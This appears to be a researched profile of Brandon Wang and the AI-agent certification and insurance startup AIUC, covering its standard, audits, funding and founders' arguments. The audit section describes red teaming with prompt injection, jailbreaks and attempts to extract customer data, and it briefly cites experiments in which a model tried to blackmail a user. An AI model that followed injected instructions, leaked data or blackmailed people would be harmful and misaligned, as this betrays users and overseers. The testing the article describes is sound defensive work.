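# Brandon Wang's career and the founding of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC)

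## Who is Brandon Wang, and what does AIUC do?

Brandon Wang is co-founder and chief technology officer of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup that certifies and insures AI agents. His co-founders are Rune Kvist, the chief executive, and Rajiv Dattani. They announced the company on 23 July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that it had raised $40 million by September 2026. At the launch, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) described Wang as a Thiel Fellow (Peter Thiel's foundation gives these fellows grants to leave or skip university) and the founder of an earlier consumer underwriting business.

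An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on a user's behalf with little human supervision. A customer-service agent may issue a refund, and a coding agent may change a company's live software, without a person approving each step. A person can catch a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent may act on its own mistake before anyone notices. AIUC's business is based on the suspicion that large companies hold back from buying agents because nobody can tell them who pays when this happens.

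### Underwriting and the price of a risk

Underwriting means judging how likely and how costly a loss is, then deciding whether to take on the risk and at what price. Suppose a software company's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. The expected loss is 2% of $1 million, or $20,000 a year. An insurer that adds a 50% margin for expenses, profit and uncertainty charges a premium of $30,000. If the company installs a safeguard that halves the chance to 1%, the expected loss falls to $10,000 and the premium, at the same margin, falls to $15,000. The company saves $15,000 a year on its premium, so the safeguard pays for itself if it costs less than that.

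Two things have to hold for this to work. The insurer needs some basis for the 2%, and it needs to know that the safeguard exists and does its job. Car insurers have decades of claims to go on. For agents there is very little, and Dattani argued in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast interview with him and Kvist, that older AI losses would be a poor guide anyway, since they come from a time before large language models. He added that companies tend to write off their smaller AI losses, so insurers never hear of them. (The host, Nathan Labenz, is an investor in AIUC, though he put several hard questions. Wang did not take part.)

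Kvist said in the same interview that most existing policies do not mention AI, which leaves insurers and customers unsure what they cover. Some insurers have removed the uncertainty by excluding AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* treats this as a structural problem. It cites a 2025 assessment in which the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, found that generative AI failed three of nine standard criteria of insurability and strained five more. The most serious failure was that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or how well they govern them. AIUC's standard and audit are meant to provide that information.

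### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC-1 is the company's standard for testing and certifying AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that gave input on the standard, has summarised its six domains. Data and privacy covers customer data policies, access controls and safeguards against leaks or unauthorised training on customer data. Security covers resistance to attack, especially prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Safety covers harmful outputs, and reliability covers hallucinations (false claims stated confidently) and unauthorised tool calls. Accountability requires named owners, approval processes and a plan for failures. Society covers guardrails against the use of an agent in cyberattacks.

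Much of this builds on older frameworks. At the launch, Insurance Journal named the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency; the EU AI Act; and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains. Resilient Cyber adds ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and the security group OWASP's list of the ten leading language-model risks. AIUC set out to add detail that an outsider can check. The NIST framework is guidance and doesn't lead to a certificate, while ISO 42001 certifies the management system around an agent without testing how the agent behaves.

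Kvist said the company met more than 500 people at enterprises that deploy AI, mostly security leaders and lawyers, to find out what worried them. He described the resulting standard as remarkably uncontroversial, because in many places it requires vendors to disclose what they do and lets buyers decide whether that is good enough. A hospital and a retailer, for example, will tolerate different risks. People disagreed more about societal harms, since a bank buying a coding tool may not care whether the tool could help someone mount a large cyberattack. AIUC kept requirements covering such harms, reasoning that one bad incident could chill a whole industry.

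The company revises the standard as agents change. Dattani described a quarterly process that draws on certified vendors, academic researchers, makers of safeguards and a group of corporate risk officers. The standard's size has barely changed. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls for the January 2026 version. Lovable (2026), whose product writes software from plain-language instructions, counted 51 requirements when it announced its certificate in July 2026. The two may count differently.

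### How an audit tries to make an agent fail

Before signing a contract, AIUC compares the vendor's existing practice with the standard row by row, which Kvist said takes no more than a day. The audit itself has two parts. In one, reviewers read internal policies and code to check for safeguards, such as a filter that compares the agent's answers with its source documents, and an incident response plan. In the other, called red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get the agent to leak data, invent facts or act dangerously. Red teaming shows whether the safeguards work under attack, and Kvist said that the testing "really grounds everything".

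AIUC starts with a database of incidents when it builds test cases. Some are public failures, such as the Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, and others come from research, including experiments in which a model tried to blackmail a user. AIUC sorts the incidents by type of harm and attack, adds newly published jailbreaks, and runs the resulting scenarios against the agent. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, reported that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. It took the result as confirmation that they were robust, but did not give a failure rate in its announcement.

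Kvist said that in a first round an agent may fail up to 25% of the time on certain kinds of attack. After the vendor has added filters or monitoring, he said, the rate often drops by 90%, which would take the worst case to 2.5%. These are the company's own figures, and they describe attacks the testers already knew about. Labenz pressed him on this limit, citing *The Attacker Moves Second*, a research paper in which human attackers who could adapt to a defence got past essentially all the defences tested. Kvist conceded that there is no clear point to stop testing. His answer was to require vendors to go through new technical tests every quarter of the certificate's one-year term, with new attacks added as they appear.

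According to Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, accredited auditors collect the evidence and write the report, while AIUC conducts the technical testing. The first accredited auditor was Schellman, a US compliance firm. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI offers the same service for the operational half, which covers governance, policies and processes. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) describes the quarterly red teaming as third-party. The tester is a third party to the vendor, but it is the company that wrote the standard, or at least one that works under that company's rules.

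Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, also found two weaknesses in what a certificate covers. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which of its products counts as one and which tools and data flows the audit covers. Vendors can also satisfy some of the controls in the safety and society domains with documents alone. He advises buyers to ask exactly which agent and model version the auditors examined, and to request the latest quarterly results.

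### From test results to a policy

AIUC ties both the price and the availability of insurance to the audit. Dattani explained that red teaming produces a large amount of artificial loss data, which insurers can put into the pricing models they already use. Insurers know what a data leak or a lawsuit tends to cost, and the tests are supposed to show how often one will happen.

The second step is weaker because a test gives only the chance that an attack succeeds, and an insurer also has to know how many attacks will come. If one in forty attacks on an agent succeeds, the insurer should expect a successful attack about every four years at ten attacks a year, but 250 a year at ten thousand. (These numbers are also invented.) Red teaming can rank two agents with some confidence, which is enough to justify a discount for the safer one. Setting the level of the premium requires experience of real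 deployments, which has only begun to accumulate. Kvist plans to start with risks that cost millions or tens of millions of dollars and move up to larger ones as insurers gain confidence.

In one example from the launch, an AI sales agent accidentally exposes customers' personal data. Under AIUC-1, its vendor should already have had access controls and safeguards against leaks. Auditors would have checked that these existed, and testers would have posed as one customer and tried to get another's details from the agent. If they succeeded, the vendor would have fixed the flaws and gone through another round of testing. Any remaining failures would have affected the terms of the insurance. If the agent still leaked data in real use, the policy could pay for the fallout. Goldman rightly used the word "could", because payment depends on the policy's limits and exclusions.

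Insurers, rather than AIUC, carry the risk on the policies it sells. Dattani said that AIUC would work as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers, who collect the premiums and pay the claims. AIUC's pay depends on how profitable the policies are. In the invented example, 100 customers pay $30,000 each, or $3 million in total, against two expected claims of $1 million each. If there are four claims, the insurers lose $1 million and AIUC earns little or nothing. Dattani's reason for the set-up was that established insurers spread their capital over many unrelated risks, and so can hold this one more cheaply than a startup could.

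AIUC did not name its insurers at launch. By March 2026, GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a podcast with Dattani and a guest from Schellman, was describing cover through Lloyd's of London. Lloyd's is a marketplace where many separate underwriters take shares of a risk, so its name does not identify the insurers behind a given policy. The first policy went to ElevenLabs. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) dates it to February 2026 and lists cover for data leaks, unauthorised advice and hallucinations that cause financial loss. ElevenLabs attributed the cover to "leading insurers" and did not publish the limit or the price.

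Stan writes that with AIUC-1 "certification and liability arrive together". Kvist linked the two less closely, describing a certificate and a policy as separate yearly purchases that many of the same companies would want. Dattani separated them further, saying that nearly every valuable use of AI needs independent testing, while some low-risk uses may never need insurance.

### The comparison with SOC 2

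AIUC describes its standard as "SOC-2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is a report in which an outside auditor examines how a software firm protects the data and systems in its care. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs it. No law requires a startup to have one, but large customers ask for it before they buy, and one report saves the startup from answering each customer's security questions separately. AIUC wants its certificate to work the same way, so that a bank considering a customer-support agent would ask the vendor for its AIUC-1 report. SOC 2 covers a firm's general controls but not risks peculiar to agents, such as prompt injection, so a vendor may well need both.

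AIUC-1 is less like SOC 2 in who vouches for its auditors. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) stands behind SOC 2, whereas AIUC accredits AIUC-1's auditors itself, and Zeltser concluded that calling the framework a standard rested on AIUC's own authority. Outside bodies have since given it some of their own authority. The Cloud Security Alliance has opened its public registry to AIUC-1 certificates, and in October 2026 the AICPA joined AIUC in an assurance certification. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) reports that the certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. The partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026) in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*.

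A harder objection concerns incentives. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible, and the vendor being tested pays AIUC. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave out inflated ratings. Kvist replies that Moody's had no money at stake when its ratings proved wrong, while AIUC loses income when a certified agent causes large claims, and would go out of business if insurers stopped working with it. That difference is real, but it applies only when the vendor buys insurance. Dattani expects some vendors to buy only the certificate, and in those cases AIUC risks only its reputation.

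Startup founders, who would pay those fees, were divided from the beginning. For *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025), the newsletter Upstarts Media asked AIUC's early supporters and other AI founders for their views in the week of the launch. Their answers ranged from optimism to the complaint that this was a "new racket" for startups to pay for. Some of the people asked already backed the company, so the answers are weak evidence of how common either view was. In the same article, Kvist argued that insurance offers a middle path between those who want AI to go faster and those who fear it, because it rewards startups for building responsibly.

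That does not fully answer a complaint about cost. Labenz guessed that a certificate costs five to six figures, depending on the product, and Kvist called the range broadly correct. That could cancel out the whole $15,000 saving in the invented example, so many vendors have to recover the money through sales. The work required also varies by customer. Dattani said that AIUC's largest customer, with thousands of employees, needed a handful of hours from its engineers or security staff, while the smallest, with two or three people, needed hands-on help to put the required safeguards in place. Some founders still want insurance. Andrew Lee was launching Tasklet, an agent product that also sponsored the episode. He told Labenz that his agents had behaved well so far but that he would buy insurance anyway, if only to show it to prospective enterprise customers.

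## What did Wang do before AIUC?

AIUC's launch press release, *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M* (2025), introduces Wang in one sentence as "a Thiel Fellow who previously founded a consumer underwriting business". Consumer underwriting assesses the risk posed by individuals, such as people applying for personal loans. AIUC listed the former employers of Wang's co-founders, including Anthropic, McKinsey and the AI evaluator METR, but did not name his business or give its dates.

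Reporters repeated the sentence almost word for word. Goldman, who interviewed Kvist for Fortune, kept the phrase unchanged, as did Gallin (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round*, for the trade site Reinsurance News. Insurance Journal dropped the Thiel Fellowship and kept the rest. All three also described Dattani's work at McKinsey in the release's words. None of them named the business or quoted Wang or anyone who had worked with him. The three newsrooms very likely took these phrases from the release, so their articles don't independently confirm AIUC's statement, though it may well be true.

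### Is he the Wang of the personal site?

In *About Brandon Wang*, on his personal website, a Brandon Wang in San Francisco describes himself as a 2020 Thiel Fellow who is "currently cofounding a new company in AI safety". Before that, he was co-founder and chief technology officer of Dreambound, a career-education company, which he left at the end of 2024. About seven months later, AIUC came out of stealth in San Francisco. Its chief technology officer was also named Brandon Wang and was also a Thiel Fellow.

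Wang does not name AIUC on his site, and AIUC did not name Dreambound in its release, so it is an inference, though a strong one, that the two are the same Brandon Wang. The fellowship is the best evidence. The Thiel Foundation chose 24 people for the 2020 class, its tenth. At that rate it would have chosen a few hundred by 2025, and it is very unlikely that two of them were named Brandon Wang, lived in San Francisco, and started AI safety companies at about the same time.

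The site's home page is a weaker clue. Wang wrote there only that he was "working on something new", but his reading list included an article on how to price AI agents and another about a player who outwitted an AI agent in a $47,000 contest. Both would naturally interest someone about to insure agents, but plenty of other engineers in San Francisco were reading the same things.

By his own account, Wang worked in education, real-estate data, office software and job training before AIUC. He doesn't describe any of his earlier companies as a consumer underwriting business, so that detail fits badly with his account.

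### From school projects to Conduit

Wang says he wrote his first line of PHP, a language for building websites, in second grade. His first professional work was in education. He made an online academic planner, which he calls popular, and worked for Teach For America, a nonprofit that places teachers in low-income schools. He says he was the youngest employee in its history. Two profile sites, me.sh's *Brandon Kent Wang* and The Org, list the job as an internship, and The Org dates it to 2013.

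A nonprofit grew out of this work and, Wang says, provided extracurricular programmes at hundreds of schools from 2012 to 2020. He does not name the nonprofit, so the number of schools is hard to check. The 2012 start is a year earlier than The Org's date for the internship, so either one date is wrong or the nonprofit grew partly out of something he did earlier. He also co-wrote a 2015 book on breaking down age barriers.

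His next job was at StratoDem Analytics, which sold data science services to the real-estate industry. Wang was its first hire and directed its product work. He says he expanded the team and turned the founders' idea into a product. This is a considerable change for a services firm, which can then sell the same software many times instead of hiring more analysts as it grows. Altus Group, a real-estate data company, bought StratoDem in 2021. According to me.sh, Wang had left in November 2016, more than four years earlier, so the sale is weak evidence of his own contribution.

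Wang studied computer science and data science at Harvard, then dropped out to start Conduit. According to me.sh, he ran it from July 2016 to December 2019, which would overlap with his last months at StratoDem. The Org lists bachelor's and master's degrees from Harvard, but Wang says his only degree is his high school diploma, from Phillips Exeter Academy, a boarding school in New Hampshire. An error that large is a good reason to use such sites only for rough dates.

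Conduit was software for office workers that Wang called "an AI-driven chief of staff". It analysed a user's emails, calendar and contacts and built a relationship graph, a map of who knows whom. In a typical system of this kind, frequent emails and recent meetings make the connection between two people stronger. A salesperson who wants an introduction to a customer can then look for the colleague with the strongest connection to that customer.

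Wang writes that because Conduit came before ChatGPT, the work was "much harder and not as good". He says another company acquired Conduit in 2019 but does not name the buyer or the price, so the sale could have been a large success, or the buyer may mainly have wanted the staff.

### The Thiel Fellowship and Dreambound

Wang began working at Dreambound in January 2020, according to me.sh, and the Thiel Foundation chose him for its 2020 class of fellows. The fellowship, which the foundation started in 2011, gave each member of that class $100,000 over two years and mentorship from founders, investors and scientists in the foundation's network. Wang's fellowship would have ended well before 2025, but recipients continue to call themselves Thiel Fellows, and AIUC also described him as one.

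The foundation's class list is the best outside evidence for this part of Brandon Wang's career. It gives his location as San Francisco and his company as Dreambound, which provided low-income Americans with "planning tools and financing" for job training. Dreambound began with courses for certified nursing assistants (CNAs), who help patients with everyday needs such as washing and eating.

Athena Kan, Dreambound's chief executive, told GoSolo, a site that interviews business owners, that many people want better-paid work but can't afford the training, while employers can't find enough workers with the licences the law requires. Dreambound found job seekers a course, helped them pay for it and introduced them to employers. Kan named the healthcare companies Brookdale, Honor and Tenet as customers, and said Dreambound had helped hundreds of people into better-paid jobs.

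Enrolment was an obstacle too. According to Podbean's summary of a podcast with Kan, some training schools had no website or one that was hard to reach, and their application forms were difficult to obtain. Dreambound replaced these forms with one application that it could send to any of the 150 schools and training programmes then on its platform.

The company later focused more on search. Wang now describes Dreambound as a search engine for career education that helps millions of people change careers every year. That is probably an overstatement. On a page for schools, Dreambound put its audience at tens of thousands of students a month, which is fewer than 1.2 million a year even if each month's students were all new. The page is undated and the audience may have grown since, but looking up a course on the site does not mean someone has changed careers.

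By 2026, Dreambound's *About Us* no longer mentioned Wang. It named Kan and Shiroy Aspandiar, the chief operating officer, as co-founders, and said the two met at Harvard, talked to hundreds of people about changing careers, and cold-called every school in Indiana until one agreed to become a partner. Wang had left more than a year earlier, which would explain his absence from the list of leaders but not from the founding story. The Thiel Foundation's list is better evidence of who founded the company because it dates from the company's first years, and Wang's remark that he left Dreambound in his "cofounders' good hands" is consistent with a founding team of three.

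### Was Dreambound the consumer underwriting business?

The best case for it is how Dreambound recruited nursing assistants. On an undated page for employers, Dreambound offered to find candidates, vet them and sponsor their tuition. In return, candidates agreed to work at a partner facility for at least six months. The vetting included a written application, a check of documents such as diplomas and vaccination records, a background check and a video interview. Employers paid 10–15% of a new worker's first-year salary, but only once the worker showed up for the first day.

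If Dreambound paid the tuition itself, it was taking a risk on each candidate. Suppose a course costs $1,500 (an invented figure) and the graduate earns $19.50 an hour, the wage in a scheme Dreambound ran in Denver. A full-time year at that wage comes to $40,560, so a 10% fee is $4,056. Dreambound would then have to place 37 of every 100 people it sponsored to recover the tuition for all 100. At a 15% fee, it would have to place 25. It also promised a free replacement for any worker who left within 30 days, which would make a bad choice more expensive. Choosing whom to sponsor on those terms is much like underwriting, although the main risk is that the person drops out or finds no job.

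Dreambound still differs from an ordinary consumer lender, which expects the borrower to repay the money. Under an income-share agreement, another common way to pay for training, the student instead owes a percentage of later earnings. No loan or income-share contract from Dreambound has been found. The company referred to a "Dreambound Agreement" with its candidates, but it did not tell employers what a worker would owe for leaving before the six months were up. If the worker had to repay the tuition, the arrangement would look much more like a loan.

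In other versions of the scheme, the employer paid for the training. Kan's *Employer sponsored CNA training launches in Denver* announced a programme with one nursing school and one employer, Christian Living Communities. Applicants sent in a résumé and recorded a short video interview. Successful applicants worked full-time for a month at $18 an hour before the employer paid for their training. Their pay then rose to $19.50, and the employer expected them to stay for at least nine months. The trial month let the employer see how someone worked before it spent anything on tuition, and Dreambound had no tuition money at stake. Podbean's summary describes a similar arrangement in which care facilities chose the students they wanted to sponsor.

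The payment system that Dreambound later offered to schools involved even less risk for the company. A student could make the first payment for a course through Dreambound, which forwarded it, minus a 2.9% transaction fee, once the school had approved the student. Dreambound told schools that it made no money on this. If a student paid in instalments, Dreambound forwarded the later payments in full. If the student stopped paying, the school would have borne the loss.

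The Thiel Foundation's word "financing" could cover any of these arrangements. Another company in the same class, LendTable, gave workers cash advances so they could save enough to collect their employer's retirement contribution. Most people would readily call that consumer underwriting, since LendTable had to judge who would pay it back. Whether the term also fits Dreambound depends on whose money was at risk and what the student had promised in return.

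Wang's other companies are worse candidates. He joined StratoDem as an employee, and Conduit mapped business contacts. He lists no other company between Dreambound and the new one in AI safety, and seven months would have been a short time to found and leave an underwriting business. *12 alumni named Forbes 30 Under 30*, a notice from Harvard's engineering school about the 2021 list, calls Kan a co-founder of "Ladder" and does not mention Dreambound. Ladder may have been an earlier name for Dreambound, perhaps with a different product, or a separate venture.

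Dreambound is the most likely answer, by elimination. If AIUC meant Dreambound, its description was generous, because it called a co-founder the founder and described the whole business by one part of it, which Wang leaves out of his own account. AIUC may instead have meant a lending or insurance business that Wang ran but never listed. Wang or AIUC could settle this by naming the company.

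## How did AIUC start, and who does what?

AIUC most likely began at the end of 2024. Emergence, one of its first investors, gives 2024 as the founding year on its portfolio page, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?*, reprinted from the business magazine Inc., states that the team "officially launched in December 2024" and worked in secret until the following July. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends startups to job seekers, also put the founding in late 2024. Startup Intros' *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* gives 2025, perhaps because the company raised its first money and announced itself that year.

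The company's legal name is Caliber Labs, PBC, according to *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, its entry in Preqin's database of private investments. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Preqin also dates the company to 2024. The entry calls for some caution because it misspells Dattani's name and places the company in West Sacramento, while AIUC advertises its jobs in San Francisco.

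Preqin names only Kvist and Dattani as founders, as does the newsletter Why You Should Join, which describes both men's careers. At its launch, AIUC called Kvist, Dattani and Wang co-founders. Wang may have joined after AIUC was incorporated and still received the title, or Preqin and the newsletter may have overlooked him. He left Dreambound at the end of 2024, about when the AIUC team launched, which fits either explanation. None of these records gives the date he joined AIUC.

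### The seed round

AIUC raised its $15 million seed round in June 2025, a month before it came out of stealth. NFDG, the investment firm of Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, led the round. According to The Star, Friedman was responsible for $10 million of it. The rest came from the venture firms Emergence and Terrain and from individuals, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann and former security chiefs of Google Cloud and MongoDB. Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For* notes in an interview with Kvist that Cosmos Ventures is also a backer.

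Friedman ran GitHub when it launched Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Kvist told Goldman that customers were wary of Copilot because of the risks to intellectual property. According to Kvist, Friedman had been looking for an AI insurance startup for a couple of years and decided to invest after a 90-minute pitch. Friedman then left for Meta's new superintelligence lab.

Preqin values the company at $57.43 million after the investment. If that is right, the new investors got about 26% of AIUC for their $15 million, including about 17% for Friedman's $10 million. That would leave about 74% with the founders, their employees and any earlier backers.

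Mann's investment is a little awkward for AIUC, whose business depends on its independence. Kvist told Inc. that nobody would rely on Goldman Sachs to rate its own bonds, and that AI needs the same kind of independent judgement. A small stake held by one Anthropic co-founder doesn't give Anthropic control over AIUC's tests, but AIUC should expect questions about it.

### Three founders and their jobs

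Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, joined Anthropic in 2022 as its first product and go-to-market hire. Why You Should Join adds that he later co-founded Momentum, a startup that applied AI to sales, and served as its president. He also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, according to Emergence's *AIUC*.

Dattani had been a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, where he led work for insurers around the world, and then chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Fortune described him only as a co-founder. He and Kvist both studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford.

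Wang is the only one of the three with a public record as an engineer. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025) and Goldman both call him chief technology officer, but neither describes what he does at AIUC. His title suggests that he oversees the engineers who build the testing software.

*Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job advertisement AIUC posted in April, gives a better idea of what that engineering involves. The company wanted someone to refine the "core engine" behind its red-teaming, turn new attacks into repeatable tests, and work out how to evaluate unfamiliar kinds of agent, such as those that operate a computer.

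Much of the work comes before the first test. According to AIUC's *Forward-Deployed Engineer* (2026), from late August, each customer's agent has its own login system, interface and definition of a failure. An engineer has to read the customer's documentation, get credentials and connect the agent to AIUC's evaluation system. The company hopes eventually to run evaluations without an engineer. It has good reason to, since it requires new tests every quarter, so a hundred certified agents would need 400 rounds a year.

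The August advertisement also bears on the conflict of interest in AIUC's business. The new engineer would "make the call" on whether a customer meets the AIUC-1 standard, and would also look after that customer with a commercial colleague. Outside auditors still take part in certification, but the AIUC employee deciding who passes would also have to keep the customer happy. Kvist relies on the cost of insurance claims to keep AIUC strict, but an individual engineer may feel that pressure much less than the pressure to pass a customer. If Wang runs engineering, guarding against this would be partly his job, but AIUC did not name him in either advertisement or say who would manage the new hires.

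### Who speaks for AIUC?

Kvist is the founder who most often speaks for AIUC in public. He was the only founder Goldman quoted at the launch and the only one to speak for the company in the Inc. story. Konrad also focused his Upstarts Media article on him. Kvist gave a long solo interview for Sourcery's *Nat Friedman Leads $15M Seed in AIUC* about how AIUC tests agents and models the risk that they go wrong. In February 2026, he discussed the first insurance policy with TBPN Digest and provided AIUC's quote for the announcement by ElevenLabs, which bought the policy. He was also the guest on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, in an episode that Neely cited that September.

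Dattani appears less often. He joined Kvist on The Cognitive Revolution in November 2025 and explained the standard on GRC Engineer's podcast in March 2026.

Wang took part in none of these interviews, so the public explanation of AIUC's testing comes from the two founders who are not known as engineers. AIUC sells mainly to security chiefs, lawyers and insurers, so it makes sense for the chief executive and the former insurance consultant to speak for the company. Wang does appear in the founders' photograph in Fortune and Upstarts Media, and he signed the three founders' July 2025 essay on insurance and AI risk. As chief technology officer of a small company, he may still have a great deal of influence inside it.

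Goldman reported Kvist's prediction that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030. In the Inc. story from the same week, Kvist applied the $500 billion to companies' adoption of AI over the next five years, with insurance growing alongside it. The Inc. version is much easier to believe. Why You Should Join put worldwide cyber insurance premiums at about $15 billion in 2023 and cited an estimate that AI liability premiums could reach $4.7 billion a year by 2032. The figure Goldman reported is more than 100 times that estimate, and for two years earlier. One of the reporters may have misunderstood Kvist, but this is hard to check with so few people quoted.

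### From five people to $55 million

AIUC had five people when it came out of stealth, and Kvist told Inc. that the company intended to double that within a year. Its early customers included Cognition, which makes a coding agent, and the customer-service companies Intercom and Ada. The newsletter Why You Should Join says Ada's test results helped it deploy its agent at one of the world's largest social media platforms. AIUC promises its customers this kind of sale, but the newsletter was recommending AIUC to its readers and does not name the platform.

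The policy for ElevenLabs followed in February 2026. According to TBPN Digest, customers buy cover for the three to five risks that worry them most. Why You Should Join had earlier described policies with limits of up to $50 million. A single claim of that size would have been more than three times AIUC's seed funding, which shows how much it depends on the established insurers who carry the risk. Kvist expected AIUC to lose money at first while it collected the data to price these risks more precisely.

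ElevenLabs may be more valuable to AIUC as a route to other customers than as a customer itself. ElevenLabs says businesses have deployed more than three million voice agents through its platform, and an agent built there can be up to 75% of the way to certification from the start. One customer, whose agent answers questions about property, got its certificate in four weeks. If one in a thousand of those agents went through certification, AIUC would have 3,000 to test and could not connect each one by hand. That is probably why it is interested in doing without the engineer.

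By August 2026, AIUC was naming more customers. *Founder's Office* (2026), another of its job advertisements, said the company was working with ElevenLabs, the coding company Lovable, the legal AI company Harvey, the automation company UiPath and Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent. Later that month, AIUC added Cursor, a code editor. Its list of certified companies included only ElevenLabs, Intercom, UiPath and Lovable, though it promised to announce more soon. Harvey and Cursor may still have been going through certification. AIUC did not say which of these companies had also bought insurance.

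AIUC also expanded the group of corporate security chiefs who advise on the standard, from more than 100 in April to more than 250 in August. By then it had separate teams for delivery, engineering, sales and standards.

New money helped to pay for this. AIUC very likely raised a second round of $40 million, which brought its total to $55 million. The round probably closed between late April and early August 2026. In both August advertisements, AIUC said it had raised $55 million from Ribbit, First Harmonic and Friedman. Neely wrote in September that AIUC "has raised $40 million", which is exactly the $55 million minus the $15 million seed round. Neither Ribbit nor First Harmonic was among the seed investors named at the launch, and in April AIUC was still mentioning only the seed round.

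### Is Wang still chief technology officer?

Wang probably still works at AIUC, but the evidence is old. The news articles that give his title date from July 2025, and no later record confirms it. In April 2026, AIUC listed the Thiel Fellowship among its team's backgrounds, which would fit Wang. The fellowship was missing from both August versions of the list, but this is weak evidence that he left, because AIUC changes the list often. Perplexity and Weights & Biases disappeared at the same time as the fellowship, and Palantir and Amazon were listed in early August but gone by the end of the month.

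His personal site doesn't help much either. In June 2026, its home page still had the line about "something new", which may date from before the launch.

In September 2026, Kvist and Dattani published another article on insurance and AI, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, on the legal and security site Lawfare. Wang, who had signed the founders' essay 14 months earlier, was not an author. The third author was Cristian Trout. A note in Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) identifies him as a research fellow at AIUC. He had written about insurance for AI before joining the company, so he was a natural co-author whether or not Wang was still at AIUC.

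## What have Wang and his co-founders argued about AI risk?

Wang, Kvist and Dattani argue that insurers can make AI safer without slowing it down. They made this case in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a July 2025 essay that shares its title with the later podcast interview. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. All three signed the essay without indicating who wrote which part, so it is unclear which ideas were Wang's.

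The founders compare AI policy to walking a tightrope. They write that "China could dominate the 21st century" if the West slows down alone, and that accidents will halt progress, as they did for nuclear power, if it races ahead recklessly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives some support for the second fear, with examples of how one careless company can do a lot of damage to its competitors. (Trout is affiliated with AIUC, though the company did not fund the research.) The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, led to a backlash that hurt the whole American industry's profits and slowed its expansion. After Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years.

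The founders' warning about China is a weaker argument, because it only counts against one country slowing down alone. When the essay appeared on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one reader proposed heavy fines for AI researchers, and another replied that countries would never cooperate. A third thought international controls on chip factories and data centres were possible, similar to the inspections of uranium enrichment. The warning is much weaker if countries can agree on controls like these.

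### The Incentive Flywheel

The founders call their alternative the Incentive Flywheel. An insurer that has to pay for AI failures wants to prevent them, so it asks its customers to meet a standard. Auditors check that they do, and the insurer charges safer customers less. When an AI system still fails, the claim shows which safeguard failed, which helps improve the standard. Cheaper cover then attracts more customers, whose claims provide more data.

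All of this depends on insurers being able to tell safe customers from dangerous ones. The founders expect them to assess risk accurately through technical testing. Hacker News reader janalsncm replied that this was "the rest of the owl", referring to a joke drawing lesson that skips from two circles to a finished owl.

The founders expect the flywheel to move faster than regulation, which they say comes from bureaucrats without technical expertise and moves "at glacial pace". An insurer can change its terms whenever a policy comes up for renewal, usually once a year. Kvist told Fortune that top-down regulation is hard to get right, but that AI companies were already walking back their voluntary safety commitments. A company can drop a voluntary commitment with few consequences, but it may lose its cover or have a claim refused if it drops a safeguard that its insurer requires.

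That threat only works on a company that needs the insurance. A startup selling agents to banks may well need it, since the banks can refuse to buy from an uninsured company. A large model developer with plenty of cash and eager customers could let the policy lapse and drop the safeguard.

### Did insurance make earlier technologies safer?

The founders use history to argue that the flywheel works. Their first example is the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer owned by its policyholders, which Benjamin Franklin helped found in 1752. Its surveyors inspected houses before it insured them, and owners of riskier houses paid more. Trout, Dattani and Kvist later wrote in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an essay Wang did not co-author, that Franklin solved the city's fire crisis "not through regulation but through market incentives".

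That gives the insurer too much credit. Franklin had organised a volunteer fire company in 1736, sixteen years before the Contributionship. A year earlier he had proposed that the city regulate chimney sweeps by licensing them and fining them if a chimney caught fire soon after they had cleaned it. With several remedies at work, it is hard to say how many fires the insurance prevented. The Contributionship also had trouble enforcing its rules once it had competition. In 1781 it stopped insuring houses with trees in front of them, and within three years a rival had opened that would insure such houses.

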